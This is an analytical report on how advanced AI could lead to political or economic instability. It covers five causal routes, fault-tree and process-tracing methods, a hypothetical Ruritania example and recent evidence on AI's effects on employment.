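# Causal pathways from advanced AI to political or economic instability

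## What political and economic instability mean, and how AI could bear on them

Political instability is a breakdown or irregular change in a country's government, such as mass unrest, a coup, state failure or the collapse of a democracy. Economic instability is a sharp, widespread loss of output, jobs, credit or confidence, as in a banking crisis or a deep recession. Scholars have long studied both, and economists, intelligence analysts and AI researchers have more recently begun to ask whether advanced AI could help cause either. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose systems at or near the current frontier, such as the models behind the leading chatbots and software agents, and the stronger systems that developers expect to follow.

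AI would rarely be the only cause of instability. A government that falls after AI has put many people out of work will probably also have had other problems, such as heavy debts, a divided elite or police who fired on a crowd. An analyst therefore has to ask which steps lead from a change in AI to a crisis and what else must be true for each step to happen, rather than just whether AI "causes" instability.

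### The two outcomes

Iran in 1979 is a clear case of political instability. After about a year of mass protests and strikes, the shah left the country in January, the army declared itself neutral in February, and the followers of Ayatollah Khomeini replaced the monarchy with an Islamic republic. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues class Iran's revolution as an "adverse regime change", meaning that central institutions suddenly lose authority or that a more radical or less democratic regime replaces them. The category also includes the collapse of the Somali state in the early 1990s, the contested break-up of the Soviet Union, and bloodless coups against democracies. They also count civil wars that kill at least 1,000 people, genocides, and mass killings of political opponents as instability. This report sets a lower threshold and includes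 mass unrest that does not remove anyone from power. Any use of base rates from their data has to account for this difference.

The definition excludes ordinary political change, even when it is large. A government can lose an election, or a coalition can collapse and be replaced under the constitution, without this counting as instability. Goldstone and colleagues exclude the negotiated division of Czechoslovakia in 1993, even though the country ceased to exist.

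Gradual decline is also distinct from instability, though the line here is harder to draw. Goldstone and colleagues count a slide away from democracy only if a country falls six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. A country that loses a point every few years may end up in the same place without ever crossing that threshold. Similarly, a decade of weak growth can cost a country more than a recession does, without any crisis occurring. War between states is also a separate subject. AI may well affect the risk of war, but war is relevant here only where it causes or results from a breakdown inside a country.

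The standard modern case of economic instability is the financial crisis of 2007–09. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve at the time, pointed out in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012) that its apparent cause was small relative to global financial markets. Contemporary data put all outstanding subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) at well under $1 trillion in 2007. Yet by the autumn of 2008 lenders were refusing to renew short-term loans, financial firms were selling assets at whatever price they could get, and credit to the wider economy was becoming scarce.

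A few years earlier, the fall in dot-com shares had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth but led only to a short, mild recession. Bernanke's main explanation is that many kinds of investors shared the dot-com losses, whereas the mortgage losses fell heavily on banks and other highly indebted firms that the rest of the system relied on. A very large loss therefore does not by itself amount to economic instability, so the value of AI shares does not measure the danger.

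### How a crisis starts: Silicon Valley Bank

Four terms help describe how a crisis develops. A shock is a change that puts a system under strain. A vulnerability is an existing weakness that makes a shock more damaging. A trigger is the event that starts the crisis, and an amplifier is a process that enlarges the shock once it has begun. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, did not involve AI, but it included all four within about a year.

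The shock was a rise in interest rates, from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent that December. When rates rise, existing fixed-rate bonds lose value. This hit every American bank, but most coped. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) identifies two weaknesses that made Silicon Valley Bank much more vulnerable. First, it had put a large inflow of deposits into long-dated bonds, and it removed its hedges against higher rates just as rates began to climb. Second, over 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, because its customers were mostly companies and investment funds with balances far above the $250,000 federal insurance limit.

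The losses stayed on paper for months. Then, on 8 March 2023, the bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The announcement triggered a run, and the next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost a quarter of all deposits and nearly three times the bank's capital. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay, and regulators closed it.

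The run itself was the amplifier. An uninsured depositor who expects others to leave has good reason to leave first. Each withdrawal brought the bank closer to selling more bonds and turning paper losses into real ones, which gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave. Social media may have sped this up. Signature Bank in New York failed on 12 March. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, found that this was probably fallout from the first failure, as reported by Fortune (2023). Signature also had its own weaknesses, including a heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

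Silicon Valley Bank's loss of $1.8 billion was small for a bank with some $200 billion in assets, but it was fatal because the bank was already vulnerable. In *Monitoring the Financial System*, Bernanke (2013) says that without vulnerabilities, a trigger may cost particular firms or investors a lot of money but will not usually produce a full-blown crisis. Since shocks are bound to come, he argues, those who monitor the financial system should concentrate on its weaknesses. That is sound advice, but supervisors can still underestimate those weaknesses. Silicon Valley Bank's could have been found, yet the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its own supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew.

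Bernanke describes vulnerabilities as the things that amplify a shock. This report distinguishes vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses, from amplifiers, which are processes, because only weaknesses can be measured in quiet times. For example, high debt is a vulnerability, and the forced selling that follows when lenders want their money back is an amplifier.

The episode also shows that a crisis can be stopped partway. On 12 March the US authorities promised to protect every depositor at both banks, and the American economy kept growing that year. Silicon Valley Bank is better described as a near miss than as a full case of economic instability. Any claim that AI would cause instability also has to allow for the possibility that someone will intervene.

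AI could fill any of the four roles. Rapid layoffs would be a shock. A cyberattack carried out with AI could be a trigger. Dependence by many banks or ministries on the same AI supplier would be a vulnerability, and a stream of convincing fabricated videos during a disputed election might be an amplifier. The distinction matters because a crisis that would have happened a month later for another reason should not be attributed to AI, even if AI triggered it.

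### Five routes from AI to instability

In this report, a route is a chain of causes and effects that leads from a change in AI to political or economic instability. Five routes cover most of what analysts worry about.

- The labour route begins with AI taking over paid work faster than people can find other jobs. Lost income then cuts spending, or turns into a grievance strong enough to produce unrest or bring down a government.
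- The financial route begins with the money that investors and lenders have put into AI. If profits fall short, share prices drop, borrowers default, and the losses may reach the banks and funds that supply credit to everyone else.
- The disruption route begins with an AI-assisted cyberattack, or with the failure of an AI system that many organisations share. Payments, power or hospitals stop working, and people lose confidence in their banks or their government.
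- The information route begins with AI-generated falsehood or persuasion on a large scale. It ends in instability only if people change what they believe about an election, a bank or their neighbours, and then act on it.
- The power route begins with control over AI. A small group in a government, an army or a company uses it to do work that once needed the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, and takes or keeps control of the state outside the rules.

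These routes depend to different degrees on AI's commercial success. Mass job losses require firms to buy AI, rely on it and need fewer people as a result, whereas a slump in AI investment requires AI to disappoint investors. The other three routes depend less on the market, since an attacker, a propagandist or a would-be autocrat needs access to capable systems, whether or not the developers make a profit.

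Evidence from late 2026 points in opposite directions on the labour and financial routes. The leading systems can write software and, running as agents, carry out long series of steps with little supervision. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), notes that they also speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. She estimates that roughly 40 percent of the world's jobs have some exposure to AI. Use in workplaces lags well behind. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) summarises the latest outlook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published on 4 December. The outlook found that fewer than 10 percent of individuals use AI every day at work, that most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise around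 it, and that there is no evidence so far that it has reduced overall employment.

That is reassuring for someone worried about jobs, at least for now, but less so for someone who has lent money to build data centres. Georgieva reports that the share of investment-grade bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, and these companies need revenue to repay them. Common Dreams' *A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario* (2026) reports that the OECD thinks a crash in AI shares or weak workplace adoption could slow growth in 2027 and 2028.

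However, AI can work very well and still be a poor investment. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that investment could fall and markets correct abruptly "even if productivity gains are realized", for instance because stiffer competition cuts the profits that AI companies can expect. Cheap, capable AI might then displace workers while the companies that built it fail to earn back what they borrowed, and a government would have to deal with both problems from the same budget.

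### Who makes these assessments

Intelligence services want warning of coups, civil wars and failing states, usually early enough for a government to respond. Goldstone and colleagues built their two-year forecasting model for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. Some services also publish regular threat assessments.

The IMF and the OECD look ahead over a similar period but study different outcomes. The OECD (2016) describes its *Economic Outlook* as a twice-yearly analysis of prospects for the next two years, and the December 2026 edition runs to 2028. The IMF's financial stability report covers threats to banks, markets and the supply of credit. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises three rising risks from the October 2026 report: an AI-driven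 market correction, a sharper rise in government borrowing costs, and cyberattacks. Two of the three belong to routes listed above. Vamvakidis and Wu add that existing weaknesses in the financial system could determine how much harm each would do, which is also Bernanke's point.

Government foresight units, such as Policy Horizons in Canada, tend to look a decade or more ahead. They mostly write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how events might unfold, and attach no probability to them.

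AI safety researchers often consider much larger outcomes, with no fixed date. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. They point out that a financial collapse or a regional war would not necessarily kill everyone, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain much more than how a disaster starts.

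These differences make it easy to misread one group's work as an answer to another's question. The IMF's financial stability report covers banks, markets and credit, so the lack of coups on its list of AI risks is not evidence that AI makes coups unlikely. Similarly, a researcher who thinks humanity may lose control of AI this century has said very little about whether a given government will survive the next two years.

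### Harm without instability

A regime can be both brutal and stable by the definition used here. Suppose a ruling party uses AI to read every message and identify every organiser, then arrests people before a protest can form. Nobody riots, the economy grows and the same leader is in office thirty years later. Most people would call this a political catastrophe, but it is not instability, because nothing has broken down and nobody has taken power irregularly. North Korea, where one family has ruled since the 1940s, is a present-day example of a brutal but stable regime.

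Goldstone and colleagues found that the odds of instability were over 30 times greater in democracies split by factionalism than in full autocracies, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. This is a pattern across countries, and individual autocracies can still collapse, as the shah's did in Iran. But the pattern does mean that a technology that helped autocrats stay in power could lower the measured risk of instability while making millions of lives worse.

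The distinction between instability and harm matters most for the power route. If a group uses AI to seize control of a democracy, the seizure is an instability outcome, and an analyst can date it and estimate its likelihood. The decades of repression that may follow are a harm, which the assessment needs to list separately. Disempowerment is an extreme case of this separation. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it need not begin with an acute disaster and could coexist with material prosperity. Similarly, a slow, permanent fall in wages would be a serious economic harm even if no crisis occurred.

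Instability can also be a change for the better. In April 1974 army officers in Portugal overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted for more than four decades, with very little bloodshed, and the country became a democracy. Goldstone and colleagues class this as a peaceful transition and leave it out of their count. The wider definition used here includes any coup, so Portugal in 1974 counts as unstable, although few Portuguese would wish the coup undone. An estimate of instability, whether low or high, therefore does not establish whether AI would change a country for better or worse.

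## Drawing a route as a chain of claims that can be tested

The claim "AI causes unrest" is too vague to test. It specifies no country or period, and it omits the steps by which a new AI system would lead to unrest. To test it, an analyst has to break it into a chain of single cause-and-effect claims and look for evidence on each one.

The debate over drought and the Syrian civil war shows why it is useful to test each link in a causal chain separately. In the World Economic Forum's *Was climate change a factor leading to Syria’s civil war?* (2015), a group of researchers described a path from human interference with the climate to severe drought, then to the collapse of farming, mass migration and conflict. They added that civil unrest never has one simple cause. In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017), Jan Selby and co-authors examined the links individually. They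 found no clear and reliable evidence that climate change had contributed to the drought. The drought had contributed to migration, but on a smaller scale than earlier papers claimed, and economic liberalisation was probably the larger cause. They also found no clear evidence that these migrants had helped cause the war.

Other researchers disagreed, and most studies up to 2018 supported the middle links, from drought to lost farm incomes and from there to migration. *The Drought–Migration–Conflict Nexus* (von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund, 2025) combined satellite data with fieldwork among Syrian farmers in Türkiye, and found that the drought had led farmers to abandon little land and that rural decline had begun before it. The dispute continues, but it is now about particular links that researchers can test with new evidence.

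### From a label to a diagram

Ruritania is a hypothetical country of 10 million people. Its call centres employ 150,000 people, mostly in the capital, to answer customers' calls for foreign companies. An official worries that AI will cause unrest there.

The analyst first specifies the country, the outcome and the period. In this example, the outcome is at least 100,000 people protesting in the capital on five days within one month, between January 2027 and December 2029. Another analyst might prefer a different threshold, but without any threshold, people can argue afterwards about whether a bad week of strikes counted.

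Next, the analyst works backwards from the outcome and asks at each stage what must already have happened. Fault tree analysis is the formal version of this method in engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside other methods from industries such as nuclear power. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. A policy can therefore block a path by removing one condition under an AND gate, but it must remove every alternative under an OR gate.

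Working backwards also helps to find missing steps. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Their example branches cover making convincing fakes, failing to detect them, and delivering or amplifying them, but none requires voters to believe the fakes. An analyst who started from the destabilised election and asked what must have happened just before it would soon identify this missing step.

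Compound claims need splitting. *Causal Power* (2026), by the Compact Institute, a policy organisation, defines an atomic claim as the smallest proposition that people could dispute on its own. If a reader could accept one part of a claim and reject another, it needs further splitting. The institute's example is "humans remain in the loop", which becomes five claims: a person has a place in the chain of decisions, gets the information needed to judge the decision, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and can change the result by refusing. "AI puts Ruritanians out of work" is also a compound claim, because clients could cut their orders without call centres dismissing anyone. Splitting also helps because causal connections are often easier to establish between events close together in time, as Mahoney (2012) notes in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*.

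After splitting, the Ruritanian chain has seven links:

AI agents take over customer calls → clients cut orders → call centres dismiss staff → dismissed staff stay poorer → they blame the government → they protest → police kill protesters → crowds pass the threshold

This is still too simple, because larger crowds may lead to more shooting, which may bring out larger crowds. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the last box back to the one before it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that standard Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to a diagram's arrows, cannot represent such loops directly. One solution is to draw each week separately, so that killings in week one affect the crowds in week two, but this requires estimating many more quantities.

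The analyst also has to add the responses that could break the chain. An event tree can show them, because it runs forwards from an event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Ruritania's government could support dismissed staff for a year, call an early election, or send police out without firearms. Each measure applies to a particular arrow in the chain. Income support might keep dismissed staff from becoming poorer, but it would come too late once police had shot someone.

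Finally, each link needs an observation that would count against it. Every figure in the table below is invented. "Measured" means someone has counted both ends of the link in Ruritania, "inferred" means the evidence comes from an earlier, similar event, and "guess" means the link rests only on judgment.

| Link | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clients that adopt AI agents cut their orders | Measured: adopters cut orders by 40 percent in a year, other clients by 5 percent | Adopters cut orders no more than other clients do |
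| 2. Call centres that lose orders dismiss staff | Measured: their payrolls fell by 30,000 | Centres shorten hours or find new clients instead |
| 3. Dismissed staff stay poorer for at least six months | Inferred: half the workers at a car plant that closed in 2015 did | Tax records show most of them back at their old pay |
| 4. They blame the government | Guess | In surveys, they blame their employers or the foreign clients |
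| 5. They protest | Inferred: pensioners did after a benefit cut in 2019 | Dismissed staff are no more common in the crowds than in the city |
| 6. Police kill protesters | Inferred: they did at two of the last five large protests | Police face several large crowds without shooting |
| 7. The killings bring crowds above the threshold | Guess | Crowds shrink in the week after a killing |

The measured links all come at the start of the route. If all 150,000 call-centre jobs disappeared and half the staff stayed poorer, 75,000 people would have the grievance. Even if all of them marched, there would be fewer than 100,000 marchers. The route therefore depends on other people joining in, and the only link that brings them in is a guess. The official would learn more from a study of how Ruritanians have reacted to past police killings than from another count of lost contracts.

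### Finding where two accounts diverge

The Compact Institute's larger aim is to compare whole accounts of the future, which it calls world models. Most of these accounts are long narratives, so it is hard to see which assumption makes one end differently from another. An analyst who draws each account as a chain can look for the claim where they diverge, a process forecasters call "crux discovery".

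One of the institute's examples compares *AI as Normal Technology*, in which adoption lags behind invention, with *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them. According to *Causal Power*, the two begin to diverge over the claim that defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time. But its explanation concerns the speed of adoption, which competition between states might increase. Someone could easily believe both that defensive AI will become stronger and that adoption will be fast. By the institute's own rule these are two claims, and the example doesn't make clear which one divides the two accounts.

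The institute also wants claims to be resolvable, meaning that people who disagree about a claim can agree in advance on what would settle it. It suggests replacing "AI can replace most human workers" with the question of whether, before 2030, an AI system will complete unaided over 80 percent of a named set of tasks that take experts more than a week. That question will have a clear answer, but it is narrower than the original claim. An AI system could complete the tasks while employers replaced nobody, because of cost, law or habit. An analyst who makes a claim more precise has to check that the new question still covers the link in the diagram.

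*Causal Power* warns that "a clean set of causal pathways can imply more certainty than evidence supports". Any diagram will leave out some causes, and the analyst has to judge where to stop splitting. The institute published the method with short illustrations and had yet to develop full models with the original authors, so the method has no track record yet. Jackson and colleagues report that some risk modellers doubt whether extra detail is worth having when data are poor, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. Extra detail also creates more ways for estimates to depend on one another. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to forty-five. A reasonable place to stop is where further splitting would no longer change what evidence the analyst looks for.

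The content of each step in a pathway matters as much as the number of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six pathways, each with a hazard, an event and a consequence. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, and geopolitical conflict. In the cyber pathway, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. An analyst can look for each of these separately, and a defender can act before or after the attack.

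The geopolitical pathway is much harder to test. Its hazard is a destabilised international environment, and Chin writes that the event "could be triggered by any event", so no observation could count against that link. Chin acknowledges that this risk fits the format poorly, and that each diagram shows only one scenario, without probabilities. The pathways still show where someone could intervene. In the pathway that begins with AI replacing workers, Chin notes that the hazard is general capability, which most people want, so much of the protection has to come later, in how society absorbs the technology.

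### What kind of evidence supports a link

Evidence is stronger when it comes from a similar place and bears directly on the cause and effect in question. Experiments and natural experiments therefore usually rank highest, followed by close study of individual cases, historical analogy, expert judgment and simulation. This order is rough, and a careful case study is stronger evidence than a badly designed experiment.

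In an experiment, researchers assign the cause at random, so that any systematic difference in results comes from it. Experiments suit links about machines and individuals, such as whether callers accept an AI agent. But researchers cannot assign coups at random, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a crowd. Standard tests of AI models are even weaker evidence about effects on society. Jackson and colleagues, writing mainly about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, consider them useful for showing that a capability exists. The tests do not measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

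A natural experiment relies on an event that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one client country barred AI from handling bank customers' calls. Ruritanian towns that served its banks would keep their jobs while similar towns lost theirs, and a researcher could compare how often people protested in the two groups. But the comparison would cover only a few thousand lost jobs in a few towns, so it could not show what would happen if the whole industry closed. It would also miss the effect of anything that reached both groups, such as a national protest movement.

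Case tracing uses documents, dates and testimony from a single episode to find out whether the cause led to the effect. It can show that a mechanism operated at least once, but not how often the same cause fails to produce the effect, and researchers tend to choose cases in which the effect occurred.

Historical analogy is looser evidence, since it can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is likely today, in a country with elections and unemployment benefits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, to argue that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. Jedlička treats such comparisons as heuristics and does not expect history to repeat exactly. People also remember the technologies that caused riots better than the many that did not.

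Expert judgment can fill gaps where there are no data, but it shows what informed people believe, not whether they are right. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without some data to calibrate on, and that few people know both AI and the field it might disrupt. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they have all read the same few papers.

Simulation can test whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, which is useful when a diagram has too many loops to reason through by hand. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models how public trust and social disruption affect each other. In the model, an AI system can be fragile even when the public trusts it highly. The paper rightly describes its results as "model implications—not empirical findings", because a simulation cannot show that its assumptions hold in any real country.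 It also cannot show the effect of anything it leaves out. Fairness is not a variable in this model, so the model cannot show whether fairer AI would make society more stable.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists trace cases using a method called "process tracing". One of its two main tests, the hoop test, checks for something that must be present if the claim is true. If it is absent, the claim is rejected, but finding it shows only that the claim could still be true.

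Mahoney takes an example from Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions. Skocpol reasoned that strong peasant communities need some land and some freedom from landlords and officials. In nineteenth-century Prussia, east of the river Elbe, peasants had at most tiny plots, and their landlords supervised them closely. The claim that this region had strong peasant communities therefore fails the test.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would exist only if the claim were true. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it does not refute the claim. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy on the night a racehorse disappears. A maid had brought the boy's supper from the horse trainer's house, and it was curried mutton, strong enough to hide the taste of opium. Only someone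 in that household could have arranged for curry that night, so the plan must have begun there.

Both tests vary in difficulty. Mahoney points out that passing a very demanding hoop test supports a claim, and that failing to find a smoking gun counts against a claim if such evidence is usually easy to find. Much evidence is only suggestive, and political scientists call it a "straw in the wind". The strength of a clue also depends on what the investigator already assumes. In Collier's example, a suspect's timid manner rules him out only if timid people never commit savage murders.

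If Ruritania did see mass protests in 2028, a hoop test would be whether the dismissals came first. A smoking gun might be messages that the organisers sent one another before the first march, calling for protests over the lost jobs. Both tests work only on events that have already happened, so a forecaster can apply them only to earlier episodes that resemble a link, or to the early links of a route already under way.

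### Common errors

People often offer evidence for the first link as evidence for the whole route. Political Violence at a Glance's *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War* quotes John Kerry, then US secretary of state, as saying that "it's not a coincidence" that Syria had its worst drought on record immediately before the war. The severity of a drought is evidence about the weather, but it doesn't show who protested or why. Sienicki and Sienicki write that each arrow requires a separate argument. Ruritania's payroll records are good evidence that call centres dismissed staff, but they contain nothing about whom the staff blamed.

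Leaving out responses is just as common. Jedlička criticises two accounts of gradual AI catastrophe, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, because every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. Unions, voters and protest movements hardly appear. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička's objection is a good one, but some responses are themselves a form of instability. A strike that won limits on AI could interrupt the labour route, while a revolt with the same aim would be political instability, so the diagram needs a branch for each. Including a response does not show that it would work, and the analyst still has to ask whether the government has the money and time.

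Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both ends of a link. The Ruritanian clients that adopted AI agents may already have been short of money and would have cut their orders anyway. In that case, the gap between 40 percent and 5 percent is accurate but overstates the effect of AI. Comparing clients with similar finances would help isolate that effect.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing AI as soon as they find another cause. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes explanations that exclude each other from those that can contribute independently to the same outcome. Proof that bread prices brought Ruritanians into the streets would not rule out job losses as another cause.

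Finally, one label can cover two mechanisms. Chin's diagram of gradual loss of control shows AI taking people's jobs until they cannot afford basic needs. To show that a technology can spread for years and then fail suddenly, Chin cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. But that crash came from trading programs reacting to one another, so it is not evidence that unemployment leads to a loss of autonomy. The two mechanisms also need different remedies. A rule that halts trading during sudden falls might prevent another flash crash, but it would not help people who had lost their jobs to AI.

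## Testing the labour route from lost jobs to unrest

For AI to cause unrest through lost jobs, several things have to happen in turn:

AI systems can do paid work → employers adopt them → employers need fewer workers of some kinds → those workers stay poorer → they form a grievance → they organise → mass unrest breaks out or a government falls

Economists have been measuring the early links since 2023 and still disagree about the results. There is little direct evidence for the later links. The best indirect evidence comes from older shocks caused by threshing machines in England in the 1830s, industrial robots in Europe, and Chinese imports in the United States.

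### Why exposure is not displacement

Many forecasts of job losses start from exposure, which is the overlap between the tasks in a job and the tasks AI can perform or help with. Georgieva's figure of 40 percent of jobs worldwide rises to about 60 percent in advanced economies. This is not a forecast that 60 percent of workers could lose their jobs, because employers may not use AI in exposed jobs, and those who do may not want fewer people.

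Suppose an agency employs ten translators and AI doubles the amount each can translate. If customers order as much as before, the agency needs only five translators. It still needs ten if lower prices lead customers to order twice as much, and fifteen if they order three times as much, even though the translators' exposure to AI is the same in all three cases.

AI could affect the work of nearly 80 million people in South-East Asia, according to *AI may affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region*, a news release from the ILO, the UN's labour agency. But the release reports that only a small proportion of them work in the most exposed occupations, and that there is no evidence so far of large-scale job losses.

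### What has happened to jobs

The most prominent evidence of harm concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

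Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. The gap is also small compared with the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the gap amounts to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job loss.

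They also say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that a degree certifies, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. For 2022 to 2024, the gap is also much smaller in a large government survey (about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero) than in the payroll records (13 points).

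A more direct test is to compare employers that adopted AI with similar employers that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as software development and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed among adopters after chatbots arrived with how they changed among non-adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Young Danes had lost ground in exposed occupations, as young Americans had, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

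The Danish result counts against the simple account in which a firm introduces a chatbot and stops hiring junior workers. However, the records end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the more capable agents that followed. The method would also miss any effect shared by adopters and non-adopters.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) reports a similar comparison in the United States, with a different result. Using the résumés of 65 million workers, Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because of slower hiring, while senior employment did not fall. The adopters were under 4 percent of firms, mostly large ones, and were probably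 more committed to AI than a Danish office that encourages its staff to use a chatbot, which may explain some of the difference.

However, the decline began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If they were too optimistic about AI, hiring may recover.

Another possible cause is remote work. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements and concluded that it is premature to blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for remote work reduces their estimate only from 18 points to 15. The teams used different data, and neither has settled the question.

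Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reasoned that if AI were shutting recent graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for jobs. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, even after including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. A graduate who works in a café instead of a law firm counts as employed, so the path into the professions could still have narrowed.

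European results are mixed too. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations. They found no difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, a Finnish working paper, reports no effect on that market.

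In October 2026, the IMF's Georgieva wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", but also that employer demand in Asia and the Pacific had declined about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations. Lee (2026) explains in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* that the 10 percent figure comes from about 40 million online job advertisements in 19 economies. It measures how far advertisements for highly exposed jobs fell compared with those for less exposed jobs. Both statements can be true, because such a fall can occur while total employment holds steady.

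Lee also reports that the decline appeared when AI could handle tasks that take a person about an hour, and did not deepen when AI could handle tasks that take a day. This is a reason not to assume that job losses will rise in step with AI's abilities, but a weak one, because employers may have been slow to use the newer systems.

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. The 3 percent figure does not include jobs that employers never advertised because of AI.

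Employers in several rich countries have been hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, and AI may well be part of the reason. Most versions of the labour route require AI to put large numbers of established workers out of work, and there is no good evidence yet that this has happened.

### How much unemployment AI could add

How much AI raises unemployment depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they stay out of work. If people lose jobs at a steady rate, the number unemployed at any moment equals the number who lose jobs each year multiplied by the average time out of work in years. Suppose AI displaces 2 percent of the workforce each year. If each person is out of work for six months, this adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point to the unemployment rate. At eighteen months, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, although the full increase takes at least eighteen months to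 build up. For comparison, American unemployment rose by about 5 points between the end of 2007 and late 2009.

The displacement rate and the length of unemployment also affect each other. When many people lose similar jobs at once, they compete for the same vacancies and take longer to find work. If displacement doubled to 4 percent a year and unemployment spells lengthened from six months to twelve, the addition to the unemployment rate would rise from 1 percentage point to 4.

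This sum leaves out the harm to people who give up looking for work or accept a job at half their old pay, because the unemployment figures don't count them. Yet lower pay can last much longer than unemployment. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* that, six years later, long-serving Pennsylvania workers whose employers had closed or shrunk still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

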